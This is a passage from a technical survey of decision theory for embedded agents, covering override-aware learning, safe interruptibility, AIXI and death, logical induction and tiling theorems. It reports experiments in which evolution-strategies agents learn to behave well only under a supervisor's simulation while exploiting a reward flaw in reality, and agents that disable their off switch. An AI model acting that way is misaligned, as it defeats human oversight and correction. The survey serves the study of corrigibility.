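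Many learning algorithms keep a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from executing action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the executed action towards

reward + γ × (estimated value of the next action),

where γ is a discount factor below 1. The algorithms differ in which next action they use:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate in the new state.
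- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's own policy, even if someone then overrides it.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is actually executed.

Evolution strategies keep no such table. They try out whole policies and favour those that earn more reward.

Overrides do not change the policy that Q-learning learns, because it credits each reward to the executed action and assumes that the best action will follow. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without overrides, provided that every action continues to be executed in every state. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for one that may change the present action. Its equations may also have no solution, for example when an override happens only if the policy chooses a particular action with probability 1. Evolution strategies account for every override,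 because overrides affect the total reward.

In one experiment, an agent could choose between a simulated and a real version of a task, and 10% of the time it got the other one. Completing the task properly earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the rewards earned 1 more in each case. Whenever the agent entered the real task, a supervisor simulated its policy and, if the simulated agent exploited the flaw, forced the real one to abort, with a reward of −3. Every one of 100 training runs gave the same policies:

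| Algorithm | Preferred task | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | real | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | real | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose the real task and always completed it properly would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by producing a policy that behaved well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

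Ignoring overrides is not always desirable. In a second experiment, a supervisor could stop an agent from moving unless it first disabled its off switch. In a third, an agent could earn a small reward by drinking whisky, which made many of its later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An engineer who wants an agent to respect the switch and avoid the whisky has to treat the two differently. If the algorithm records the action the agent chose while drunk instead of the one it carried out, the effects of drunkenness become part of the environment's dynamics, and Q-learning learns to avoid drinking. This works only when the modification depends only on the policy's choice in the current state.

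An agent that leaves its off switch alone for this reason trusts its supervisor only in a weak sense. It does not try to prevent the overrides, but it has not judged them worthwhile either. A Q-learning agent would leave the switch alone even if a vandal were operating it.

A later paper, *Discovering Agents* (2022), redraws the model as a causal diagram. The agent's decision affects the next state only through a separate chance variable, which represents the possibly overridden action. The agent sees only the current state when it chooses. Langlois and Everitt had drawn an arrow from the modification to the policy, which could suggest that the agent sees the override before choosing.

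### Interruptions that leave learning unbiased

Langlois and Everitt generalised a model from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). In one of that paper's examples, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot may learn to stay inside, even though its owners would rather it fetched boxes. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a robot that learns the task as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

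An interruption in their model temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff, without changing the agent's observations of the world. A function I gives the probability that the current situation calls for an interruption, and a cap θ limits how often the agent obeys, so the actual probability of an interruption is θ × I. The designer builds θ into the agent as the probability that it obeys once someone has pressed the button, not the probability that someone presses it.

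The cap has to start below 1, because if someone always stops the agent at the same place, it can never learn what would have happened there. The cap must also approach 1 over time, so that the button becomes reliable, but slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action. Suppose that on its nth visit to a state, the agent explores at random with probability 1/√n and the cap θ is 1 − 1/√n. On the 100th visit, the agent has a 10% chance of exploring and the cap is 90%. On the 10,000th visit, the figures are 1% and 99%.

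With m possible actions, the chance of trying a given action on the nth visit is then at least

(1/m) × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1/(mn).

The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. If the cap rose faster, say as 1 − 1/n, the guaranteed chance would be 1/(m × n^1.5), which has a finite sum, so the agent might permanently stop trying some actions. Orseau and Armstrong also allow a schedule that depends on the total time t, with exploration proportional to 1/log t and a cap of 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant.

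These conditions are not enough if the learning algorithm takes interruptions into account. In a small example with a discount factor of 0.5, an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one state or 1 per step by visiting a second state, where an operator may force it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, visiting the second state is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and staying in the first is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, visiting the second state is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that maximises reward stays in the first state, where it is not interrupted.

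Standard Sarsa learns this avoidance because it uses the executed actions. Q-learning instead learns the policy that would be best without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong modify Sarsa to do the same by drawing the next action from its own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does. Their proofs for these algorithms assume a finite set of states, each reachable from any other.

They obtain a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Its shortfall from the best uninterrupted policy goes to zero only on average over time. The agent's original exploration schedule would have allowed a cap of 1 − 1/log(log t), which is only about 62% after a million steps. They raised the cap to 1 − 1/log(t + 1), about 93% at that point, by making the agent explore more often.

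Acting as if no further interruption will occur can also be a drawback. For example, if an operator shuts a robot down at two o'clock every morning, the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong describe scheduled interruptions as an open problem that may need a completely different solution.

### Death as missing probability

An interrupted agent can resume later, but *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines agents that may stop for good. One is AIXI, a theoretical agent that cannot run on any real computer. It considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight.

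At each step, an agent in this model takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Some of the programs AIXI considers may run forever without producing the next percept, and no general method can identify them all. AIXI therefore uses semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that they may add up to less than 1. If it gives one percept a probability of 0.6 and the only other possible percept 0.3, then 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no further percepts and never acts again.

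A dead agent collects no rewards, so the time after its death adds zero to its expected reward. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. Its behaviour therefore depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies.

Suppose an agent can live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.5 each or die at once. Living is worth 5 and dying 0, so it chooses to live. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −5 but leaves dying at 0, so the agent chooses to die. In an ordinary decision problem, subtracting a constant doesn't change the choice, because it lowers the value of every option equally. Here it lowers only the value of staying alive. If the model included an explicit death state whose reward also fell to −1, ten steps of death would be worth −10, and the agent would again choose to live.

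Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If all rewards are non-negative and some available action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The van's program could make the same mistake and look for potholes if its engineers subtracted 200 from the value of every working calculation but left the value of a disruption, D, at 0.

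An agent that does not know its environment can also come to underestimate its risk of death, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it initially considers two environments equally likely, one safe and one with a 10% chance of death at every step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous one a probability of about 11%, because 0.9^20 is about 0.12, and after 50 steps about 0.5%. The danger has not changed, but only death could provide evidence to raise the estimate again, and the agent cannot learn from its death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along the path it actually follows, even when the true risk remains.

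An agent that never takes a risk does not become overconfident in this way. If jumping off a cliff is the only fatal action and the agent never jumps, it learns nothing about cliffs from surviving and can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

The paper tentatively suggests a safety mechanism based on negative rewards, in which an AI system would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. It adds that such a system would itself be dangerous.

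### Agents that their environment computes

AIXI can die, but the environment cannot damage its memory or rewrite its code. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this protection in two steps. The first step puts the agent's code and memory inside the environment. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that runs, which may be different. A separate machine still does the agent's computing, with no time limit. The second step removes this machine and has the environment do the computing too, so the agent has only as much time and memory as the environment provides.

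Write π_t for the agent's entire state at time t, and ρ for the probabilities that govern the environment. The value of a history is then

V(π_1, …, π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_1, …, π_(t−1)) × [γ_t u(π_1, …, π_t) + V(π_1, …, π_t)],

where the sum covers every possible next state, u is utility and γ_t is the weight given to time t. The best agent is the initial program, up to a given length, with the highest value. The formula has no separate term for disruption. A calculation that finishes and one that a power cut wipes out are simply two ways in which the agent's state can change.

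Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent is initially a square of cells, part of which forms a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 for every step on which the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one expected to keep it intact longest. This may require learning about the surroundings and dodging incoming patterns.

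If environments can read an agent's code, no learning agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The fairness assumptions of Demski and colleagues exclude such environments.

The formula ranks agents from outside. Demski and Garrabrant object that this relies on a sort of superintelligent designer who sees all of reality and chooses an agent to put in it, whereas a real agent has to reason from within. Orseau and Ring accept that only whoever writes the initial program makes a genuine choice. They also avoid the problem of self-reference by leaving each program to handle it as well as the environment allows.

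Fallenstein and Soares took up that problem in a later paper. According to *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment may reason incorrectly and put off an important task forever.

The five approaches compare as follows.

| Model | What is disturbed | Who sets the probability | Conclusion |
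|---|---|---|---|
| Trembling hand (Selten) | single actions | the analyst, who lets it shrink to zero | avoid choices that are safe only if nobody slips |
| Modified actions (Langlois and Everitt) | the action executed | the supervisor, hardware or environment | the learning algorithm decides whether an agent resists |
| Safe interruptibility (Orseau and Armstrong) | the experience from which the agent learns | the designer, who caps it below 1 | a suitable learner acts as if interruptions were over |
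| Missing probability (Martin and colleagues) | the agent's existence | the environment, as the agent models it | the sign of the rewards decides whether the agent seeks death |
| Space-time embedding (Orseau and Ring) | the whole agent | the environment's own rules | choose the initial program that will do best in its surroundings |

### Vanishing, fixed and action-dependent probabilities

A probability that shrinks to zero can only break ties. With D = 0, the van's program should take the fast route whenever its extra risk is below 5%, so it should still take that route when the extra risk is vanishing. A vanishing risk would change its choice only if the routes were otherwise equally good, as the two rows were in the first trembling-hand game. If B's payoff against L in that game had been 2.1, vanishing trembles would not have removed (B, L). A fixed 10% chance of a slip would have removed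 it, because B's expected payoff would then be 1.89 and T's would still be 2.

A probability of disruption that is the same for every route does not change which route is best, but it changes how much the program should do now to help its later self. Suppose that preparing some data reduces today's reward by 3 and makes tomorrow's calculation worth 4 more if it runs. With a negligible risk of disruption, the preparation is worthwhile. With a 30% risk, the expected benefit is only 2.8, so the program should skip it. In the model of Martin and colleagues, a fixed chance of death at every step has the same effect as a lower discount factor. A 10% chance turns a factor of 0.5 into 0.45, which makes distant rewards count for less.

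When the probability of disruption depends on the action, the agent has a reason to change its behavior. It may avoid the rough road, disable its off switch or, if it values disruption, seek it out. But an action can be correlated with a fault without causing it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray might damage its circuits and make it go right, but it would then be insane and much else would go wrong. If the agent reasons that going right would mean it had gone insane, it will always go left, even if the right path is better. The agent at Troll Bridge made a similar inference.

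For example, suppose that going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 12, but that on one day in 1,000 a fault sends the agent right and the outcome is worth −50. If the agent otherwise always goes left, faults caused every right turn in its records, so it values going right at −50. If it also goes right at random on 1% of the remaining days, faults cause about one in eleven of its right turns. Its estimate rises to about 6.4, which is still below 10, so it keeps choosing left. If it goes right at random on 10% of those days, the estimate is about 11.4, and the agent learns that going right is better. The exploration has to be frequent compared with the faults. If it shrank to zero while the faults stayed at a fixed rate, the error would return.

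Selten's trembles don't cause this confusion, because a slip at one point isn't evidence of how the player will choose later. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), a reader proposed something similar for embedded agents, giving every action an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any positive real number, so that the agent could evaluate the action without ever taking it by chance. Garrabrant replied that this would amount to giving the agent a private source of randomness and a promise that nothing else in the world depends on that source. Real exploration requires no such promise, but an agent that explores often enough will eventually try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off.

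## How can an agent trust reasoning it has not yet carried out?

Theorem 3 assumed that the van's program would not underestimate the result of a calculation it had no time to do. An agent with limited time needs a way to make such estimates, both about mathematics in general and about its own later reasoning. Demski and colleagues propose starting from logical induction.

### A market in logical sentences

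*Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 0.7 today, anyone can buy or sell today at 70 cents a share. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. On day n, it might output every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most n characters.

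The traders are computer programs. Each day, a trader takes all the prices so far as input and outputs how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Its computing time on day n can grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that this particular limit is not crucial.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains have no limit, where what counts as possible on a given day depends on the theorems published so far. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the first proof appears on day 10. Before then, the trader could be down as much as 4.50 dollars, because no published theorem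 rules out that its shares are worthless. On day 10 it holds ten shares that cost 5 dollars and are worth 10, and after that its profit grows by 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents spends 5 dollars. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars, since at least one of A and B must be true. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep offering both at those prices.

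Sentences about the market itself can lead to a paradox. Let χ be "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and traders gain by buying it. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and they gain by selling. *Logical Induction* avoids this paradox by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between. If there is one such sentence for each day, an inductor's prices for them converge to 50 cents, and no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 the next price will be on.

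The paper also gives an algorithm that produces such a market. The algorithm limits how much each trader can lose and combines the traders into a single trader that exploits the market if any efficient trader does. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true. Continuity guarantees that such prices exist. The combined trader's total gain therefore never exceeds ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

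### What an inductor learns, and when

Suppose a program can quickly write out a series of theorems, one a day, whose proofs are very long. If the inductor kept pricing these theorems below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again. The price of the nth theorem on day n must therefore approach 1 dollar, even if the deductive process will not prove it for thousands of days.

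An inductor based on PA also comes to trust PA, in a limited sense. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor becomes almost certain by day n that no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) symbols or fewer. But it never becomes certain that PA is consistent, and the probability it assigns to that statement stays strictly between 0 and 1. The agents of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could not use this partial confidence, because they acted only on proofs.

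All of these guarantees concern the limit. A trader exploits a market only if its gains are unlimited, so a market that loses a million dollars to some trader and then stops losing can still be a logical inductor. A logical inductor also remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. The definition therefore does not guarantee good prices on day 100, or even on day 10^100. *Logical Induction* adds that its algorithm has poor bounds on how fast it converges, uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose what to think about. If the van's program were a logical inductor, the firm would know that the program's estimates of contracts will eventually become good, but not whether this will happen this year.

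### Trusting later estimates

Write E_n(X) for the inductor's estimate of a quantity X on day n, and f(n) for some later day. *Logical Induction* proves that, for any series of quantities X_n that a program can write down efficiently, the difference

E_n(X_n) − E_n(E_f(n)(X_n))

tends to zero. In the limit, the present estimate equals what the inductor now expects its later estimate to be. Suppose the inductor thinks that further calculation will bring its probability for some sentence to 0.9 with a 30% chance and to 0.2 with a 70% chance. Its probability today should then be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. If the price were predictably too low today, a trader could buy now and sell later.

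The self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly, it states that in the limit

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

The van's program may currently give the first contract only a 20% chance of being the better one. But if it supposes that tomorrow's longer calculation will put that chance above 95%, its own probability under that supposition is at least 95%. The theorem has the same form as Total Trust, with the agent's later self as the expert.

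The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold p with a gradual one, so that a later probability just above p has very little weight. This is needed because of another self-referring sentence. Let φ be "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, then φ is false, and the present inductor should be sure of that instead of deferring. With the gradual threshold, the inductor can defer to its later self in general and still disagree with it about such sentences.

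These results cover beliefs but not choices. The van's program could trust tomorrow's estimate of each contract and still want to change how tomorrow's program chooses between them.

### A tiling theorem for a fixed number of steps

Sam Eisenstat proved a restricted tiling theorem for an agent that uses a logical inductor. Each day the agent chooses 0 or 1, and a known, computable function gives the utility of the whole infinite sequence of choices. The agent estimates the utility of choosing 0 today and of choosing 1, assuming that it will make all later choices itself, and picks the option with the higher estimate. Later choices affect the total less and less, so the proof rescales utility each day to keep the effect of that day's choice from shrinking toward zero.

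Let B be another program that could take over for the next c days. The theorem is that for any fixed c and any efficiently computable B, the benefit the agent expects from handing over to B shrinks to zero or becomes negative. To see why, let V_k be today's estimate of utility if B makes the next k choices and the agent makes all the others.

1. The agent takes the action it values most, so V₀ is at least V₁.
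2. Because present estimates match expected later ones, V₁ equals what the agent now expects to estimate tomorrow, after B has made one choice.
3. Tomorrow the agent will again take the action it values most, so that estimate will be at least as high as it would be with B making the next choice too. V₁ is therefore at least V₂.
4. Repeating the argument shows that V₀ is at least V_c.

Each comparison holds only in the limit and also assumes that the agent values "whatever I choose" as highly as the specific action it will choose. This must remain true even if B made the previous c choices. There are 2^c possible records of those choices, which is 8 for three days and about a million for twenty. For a fixed c, all the errors are small after some day.

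If the number of days grows over time, there may never be a day when all the conditions hold. Suppose one condition is added each day, and condition number t takes 2^t days to become approximately true. On day 1,000, only nine of the thousand conditions hold. An agent may be sure that it would reach its goal if it kept going, but not start because it might give up on the way. If it gives itself a 99% chance of continuing at each step, it has to give itself only about a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps.

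Eisenstat's theorem also assumes that some efficiently computable bound on the errors goes to zero. Step 3 depends on what today's agent expects of tomorrow's estimates. Otherwise, those estimates might converge so slowly and irregularly that no efficient program could bound how far apart they still are. No trader could then profit from the convergence, so nothing would force today's prices to reflect it.

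B must also be "blind", meaning that it works out its actions without looking at its surroundings or the inductor's prices. The agent can simulate such a program in advance. An agent considering rewriting itself would more often compare itself with a program of similar complexity, which the theorem does not cover. The agent must also remember its past actions. If its later self will have forgotten that B took over, today's agent knows something that the later estimate leaves out, so it has less reason to defer to that estimate.

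Some environments violate the assumption. For example, an environment might predict which of two actions the inductor will choose, then give 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The agent then values "whatever I choose" at 0 but each specific action at about ½, so it has a reason to modify itself. The fairness assumptions of Demski and colleagues exclude such environments.

Eisenstat's agent knows how utility depends on its actions, so it can work out afterwards what a different choice would have earned. This lets it learn to take the ten-dollar bill instead of the five and to cross Troll Bridge. But it treats other agents' predictions of its choice as fixed, so it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent that instead conditions on its own choice gets no feedback on actions it never takes. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that such an agent may not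 learn to take the ten dollars. Self-modification raises the same difficulty, since an agent that never rewrites its code gets no evidence about what a rewrite would do.

### When the prior is close to arbitrary

The other obstacle in that post is that logical inductors offer no way to be updateless about computations. UDT relies on the agent's prior, which for an inductor would be its prices on some early day. Those prices can be almost anything. Suppose the better contract depends on whether a certain digit of π is even, and the early price of "even" happens to be 99 cents. A program that stuck to this prior would still choose as if the digit were even after calculating that it is odd. To avoid this, the program has to use some of its later reasoning, but UDT solves counterfactual mugging by having the agent refuse to update on what it has learned.

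Demski and colleagues look for a solution in the biased-coin version of counterfactual mugging. In their version A, Omega's prediction takes the demonstration flips as given. Paying is then worth −10h + 100(1 − h), where h is the chance of heads after those flips, so the agent should stop paying once h exceeds 10/11, the value it reaches after nine heads in a row. In version B, the prediction covers all the flips the agent might have seen, and the agent should always pay.

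To see why the versions differ, suppose an agent changed its policy from always paying to refusing after ten heads in a row. Before any flips, the probability of ten heads in a row is 1/11 and the probability of eleven is 1/12.

| Effect of refusing after ten heads | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Saved when the final flip is heads | 10 × 1/12 ≈ 0.83 | 10 × 1/12 ≈ 0.83 |
| Lost when the final flip is tails | 100 × (1/11 − 1/12) ≈ 0.76 | 100 × ½ × 1/11 ≈ 4.55 |

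In version A, refusing loses the reward only in the rare case that ten heads come before a tail. In version B, refusing lowers the chance of a reward whenever the final flip is tails, regardless of the earlier flips.

Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations as it treats the demonstration flips. The agent would act on the result of a calculation unless its response also mattered in cases where the calculation came out differently. A bad prior would then do little harm in ordinary decisions. When the van's program chooses a contract, for example, usually nobody rewards it for what it would have done if the digit had been even. They do not yet know how to build such an agent.

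### Treating thoughts as observations

One difficulty is defining what such an agent observes. A coin flip has two possible results, but an hour of thinking can change an agent's beliefs in ways that no short list of sentences describes. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire list of probabilities as its observation, so a policy assigns an action to every such list the agent might have.

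A logical inductor has no natural way to assign probabilities to these observations. On any day it prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that spelled out all of those prices would be far longer than any of them. Eisenstat's unpublished proposal, Bayesian Logical Induction, takes advantage of the fact that an inductor remains an inductor whatever prices we give to sentences that are too long for the market to have reached. He keeps the market's prices for the shorter sentences, after rounding them, and sets the prices of the long ones to satisfy two conditions:

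- If the agent supposes that tomorrow's price list will be Q, its probability for any sentence is the price of that sentence in Q.
- Today's price of a sentence is the average of its prices in all of tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each list is.

Suppose today's price of "the first contract is better" is 0.5, and tomorrow's list will put it at either 0.9 or 0.3. Today's agent must then give the two lists probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, since 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the price rises to 0.9, the agent has learned which list is real and made an ordinary Bayesian update. UDT can then treat the change as an observation and consider what the agent should do after each possible list.

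The conditions also allow a useless solution, in which the agent is certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. If a price did change, the agent would have given that change probability zero. Its beliefs about shorter sentences would probably contradict this certainty, because an inductor learns that its prices change. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete.

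They suggest adding a requirement that the estimates for A and B sum to the estimate for A + B. Martín Soto proposed another requirement, that an agent's confidence in a general statement carry over to every instance of it, including those too long for the market. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these requirements would make UDT 1.0 work for agents with computational uncertainty. Soto and Demski had already defined a form of UDT for logical inductors in 2023, but Demski and colleagues describe it as not very good, and it did not lead to a tiling theorem.

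### Soto's case against relying on updatelessness

Soto also doubts that an updateless agent would gain much even if these problems were solved. In *updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he argues that such an agent must decide in advance how much its actions will depend on what it later learns about other agents. More dependence helps it respond well in some situations but lets other agents exploit it in different ones. The best policy depends on the agent's prior, so no single policy is best for every agent.

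Suppose two programs each demand a share of 100 dollars and get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. A program that always accepts what the other leaves will face demands for 99 dollars from anyone who knows its policy. A program that insists on 60 dollars avoids this, but gets nothing if the other also insists on 60. Each may have chosen the best policy under its own prior. Soto compares this to agents with different ideas of what is fair.

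Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never has to remain ignorant, except when another agent might punish it for learning, and that the punisher should lose by doing so. Soto agrees that an agent that wants to maximise expected value under a given prior should be updateless, but he disagrees about how agents with different priors will get on. He had found no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would end up with beliefs, or ideas of fairness, that let them coordinate well.

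Another reader questioned the policy of always cooperating with copies of oneself, because a modified copy could exploit it. Someone answered that a single defection would show the other agent was not a true copy. The reader replied that in complex environments, an agent would need some threshold of evidence before it stopped cooperating, and an impostor could keep its defections just below that threshold.

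As a compromise, an agent could be updateless about observations but update on the results of computations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, doesn't have to act on an inductor's arbitrary early prices, and still pays in ordinary counterfactual mugging. But if Omega used a digit of π instead of a coin, and the agent had already calculated the digit, it would refuse to pay. Before calculating the digit, it would want to bind itself to pay, so it would not tile in such cases. One defender of the compromise accepts this loss because they seem unlikely to be common.

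### Oracles and agents that predict themselves

The reflective oracle model avoids computational uncertainty by assuming that an agent can look up answers it could never compute. A program can query the oracle about whether any program, including itself, will output 1 with a probability above some threshold. The oracle's answers must be consistent even when programs act on them. Suppose a program queries whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 1 if the answer is no and 0 if the answer is yes. Either definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no with equal chance, which makes the probability exactly one half. This is allowed because the oracle may give either answer when a probability lies exactly on the threshold. A logical inductor reaches a similar balance on sentences about its own prices, but only approximately and after a long time.

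*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI with reflective oracles. AIXI cannot consider a world that contains another agent like it, because no computer could simulate that agent. The paper's agents use an oracle to include such worlds among their hypotheses, and they predict their own actions as well as their observations. If the true world is among their hypotheses, their predictions converge to the truth, and each agent can correctly predict others that are predicting it.

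Because such an agent is uncertain about its own actions, it can treat them as evidence about similar agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If an agent thinks that the other player will make the same choice with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r), so cooperating is better when r is above 5/7. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues have some reason to expect similarity because they start with a bias towards simple worlds, and a world with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents.

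The framework explains how agents can predict one another, but an agent may still want to change how it will decide later. The framework's agents update on what they observe and reason in line with evidential decision theory. In counterfactual mugging, they would presumably refuse to pay after seeing heads, so before the toss they would want to change themselves into agents that pay.

### Testing promises instead of pricing sentences

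In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of bounded inductive rationality, an agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then sees the actual reward. Competing hypotheses each specify an option to choose and a reward to expect from it. The agent does not need an oracle or a probability for every logical sentence.

Suppose the van's program estimates that it will earn 10 a day, and a hypothesis predicts that the rough road will earn 14. The program has to test the hypothesis on some days. If the rough road does earn 14 on average, the program must eventually estimate its own earnings at 14 or more. If the road earns only 9, the total shortfall keeps growing, and the program may ignore the hypothesis. The theory also requires that, on average in the long run, the program's estimates do not exceed its actual rewards. The program therefore cannot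 just raise its estimates. It has to earn at least as much as the reliable hypotheses predict.

Requiring the agent to try an option before rejecting the claim that it will turn out well directly addresses the problem of untaken actions. However, testing requires repeated decisions and an agent that survives the tests. The first test of a hypothesis that favors the rough road could destroy the computer.

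### Tiling without omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* combines this theory with Bayesian Logical Induction to weaken the assumptions of Theorem 3. The paper gives no date or author, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it must be later. It appears on the personal website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who works on AI alignment and quantitative finance. Ed is probably Eduard Kapelko, because the site lists a paper on "cyclic ablation" among Ed's projects, and Kapelko (2025) wrote *Cyclic Ablation*, about attempts to remove deception from a small language model. The tiling paper is best read as one researcher's self-published proposal.

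Besides allowing a shortfall in Faith in Joint Argmax, the paper allows the agent to be wrong about the other steps in the proof. The agent may give some probability to the possibility that the contract with the highest expected utility isn't the one from the best pair, or that its own procedure doesn't select the best action. These errors add up, so if the three shortfalls were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, no self-modifying action could beat the best ordinary action by more than 1. The paper argues that, under certain conditions, the total error, averaged over all decisions, tends to zero.

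The program's average error can tend to zero even if it never stops making errors. Suppose it overvalues self-modification by 1 on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. That is only ten of the first thousand days, so the average error is 0.01, and it keeps falling. But the program will always prefer to modify itself again on some later day. In the paper's model this does limited damage, because a self-modification fixes only one response. An agent that could rewrite its whole decision procedure might need only one such day to lose the property that was supposed to tile.

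The paper's main result also assumes that one choice does not carry information about the other. Suppose driving north has a value of 0.9 with the first contract and 0.2 with the second, while driving south has a value of 0.8 with the first and 0.1 with the second. North is better with either contract. But if the program expects to accept the second contract after driving north and the first after driving south, it values north at 0.2 and south at 0.8, so it drives south.

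The paper offers two ways to drop this assumption. An agent may settle for a pair of choices in which its route is the best one for each contract, though another pair may be better overall. Alternatively, it may keep trying every combination of route and contract. It can do this without making irreversible changes to its own code, because Fine-Grained Fairness makes each self-modification equal in value to an ordinary combination that the agent can try. However, this fairness assumption excludes accidental damage.

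The proofs also assume that the agent's probabilities satisfy the extra requirements that Demski and colleagues proposed for long sentences. Demski and colleagues only conjectured that some version of those requirements would be enough, and their account of Bayesian Logical Induction does not settle which further requirements are needed. *Tiling Without Omniscience* therefore replaces the assumption that an agent can value its later choice perfectly with conditions on learning, but it does not construct an agent that meets them.

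## When should an agent believe another agent's message?

Another agent's message is an action that the speaker chooses for its effect on what the hearer does, so the hearer has to consider what the speaker wants as well as what the speaker knows. A program that relies on its own later estimates does not have to consider whether its later self chose them to mislead it. A message may also disrupt the hearer's computation, as in the earlier bridge toll example, but the models in this section leave out that risk.

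Economists study such messages as signalling games, in which an informed sender picks a signal and an uninformed receiver responds with an action. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) gives three examples. A doctor who hangs up a forged diploma risks large penalties. A celebrity endorsement is expensive and probably easier to obtain for a good product. A friend who leaves a phone message could say anything at almost no expense.

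A costly signal can be convincing if imitating it would cost other senders at least as much as they would gain. Suppose a firm would pay a skilled mechanic 100 and an unskilled one 60, but cannot tell them apart. Each hour of a training course costs a skilled mechanic 1 and an unskilled one 2. An unskilled mechanic would gain 40 by passing as skilled, so a 20-hour course, which would cost him 40, is just long enough to remove the incentive. The skilled mechanic takes the course and is left with 80 after its cost. In the standard model, as Sobel notes, everyone except the lowest type does worse in such an equilibrium than if the receiver already knew the truth.

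### Cheap talk with a biased speaker

A message is cheap talk when neither side's utility depends directly on it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) examined how much a better-informed speaker can convey through cheap talk when the two sides want different things.

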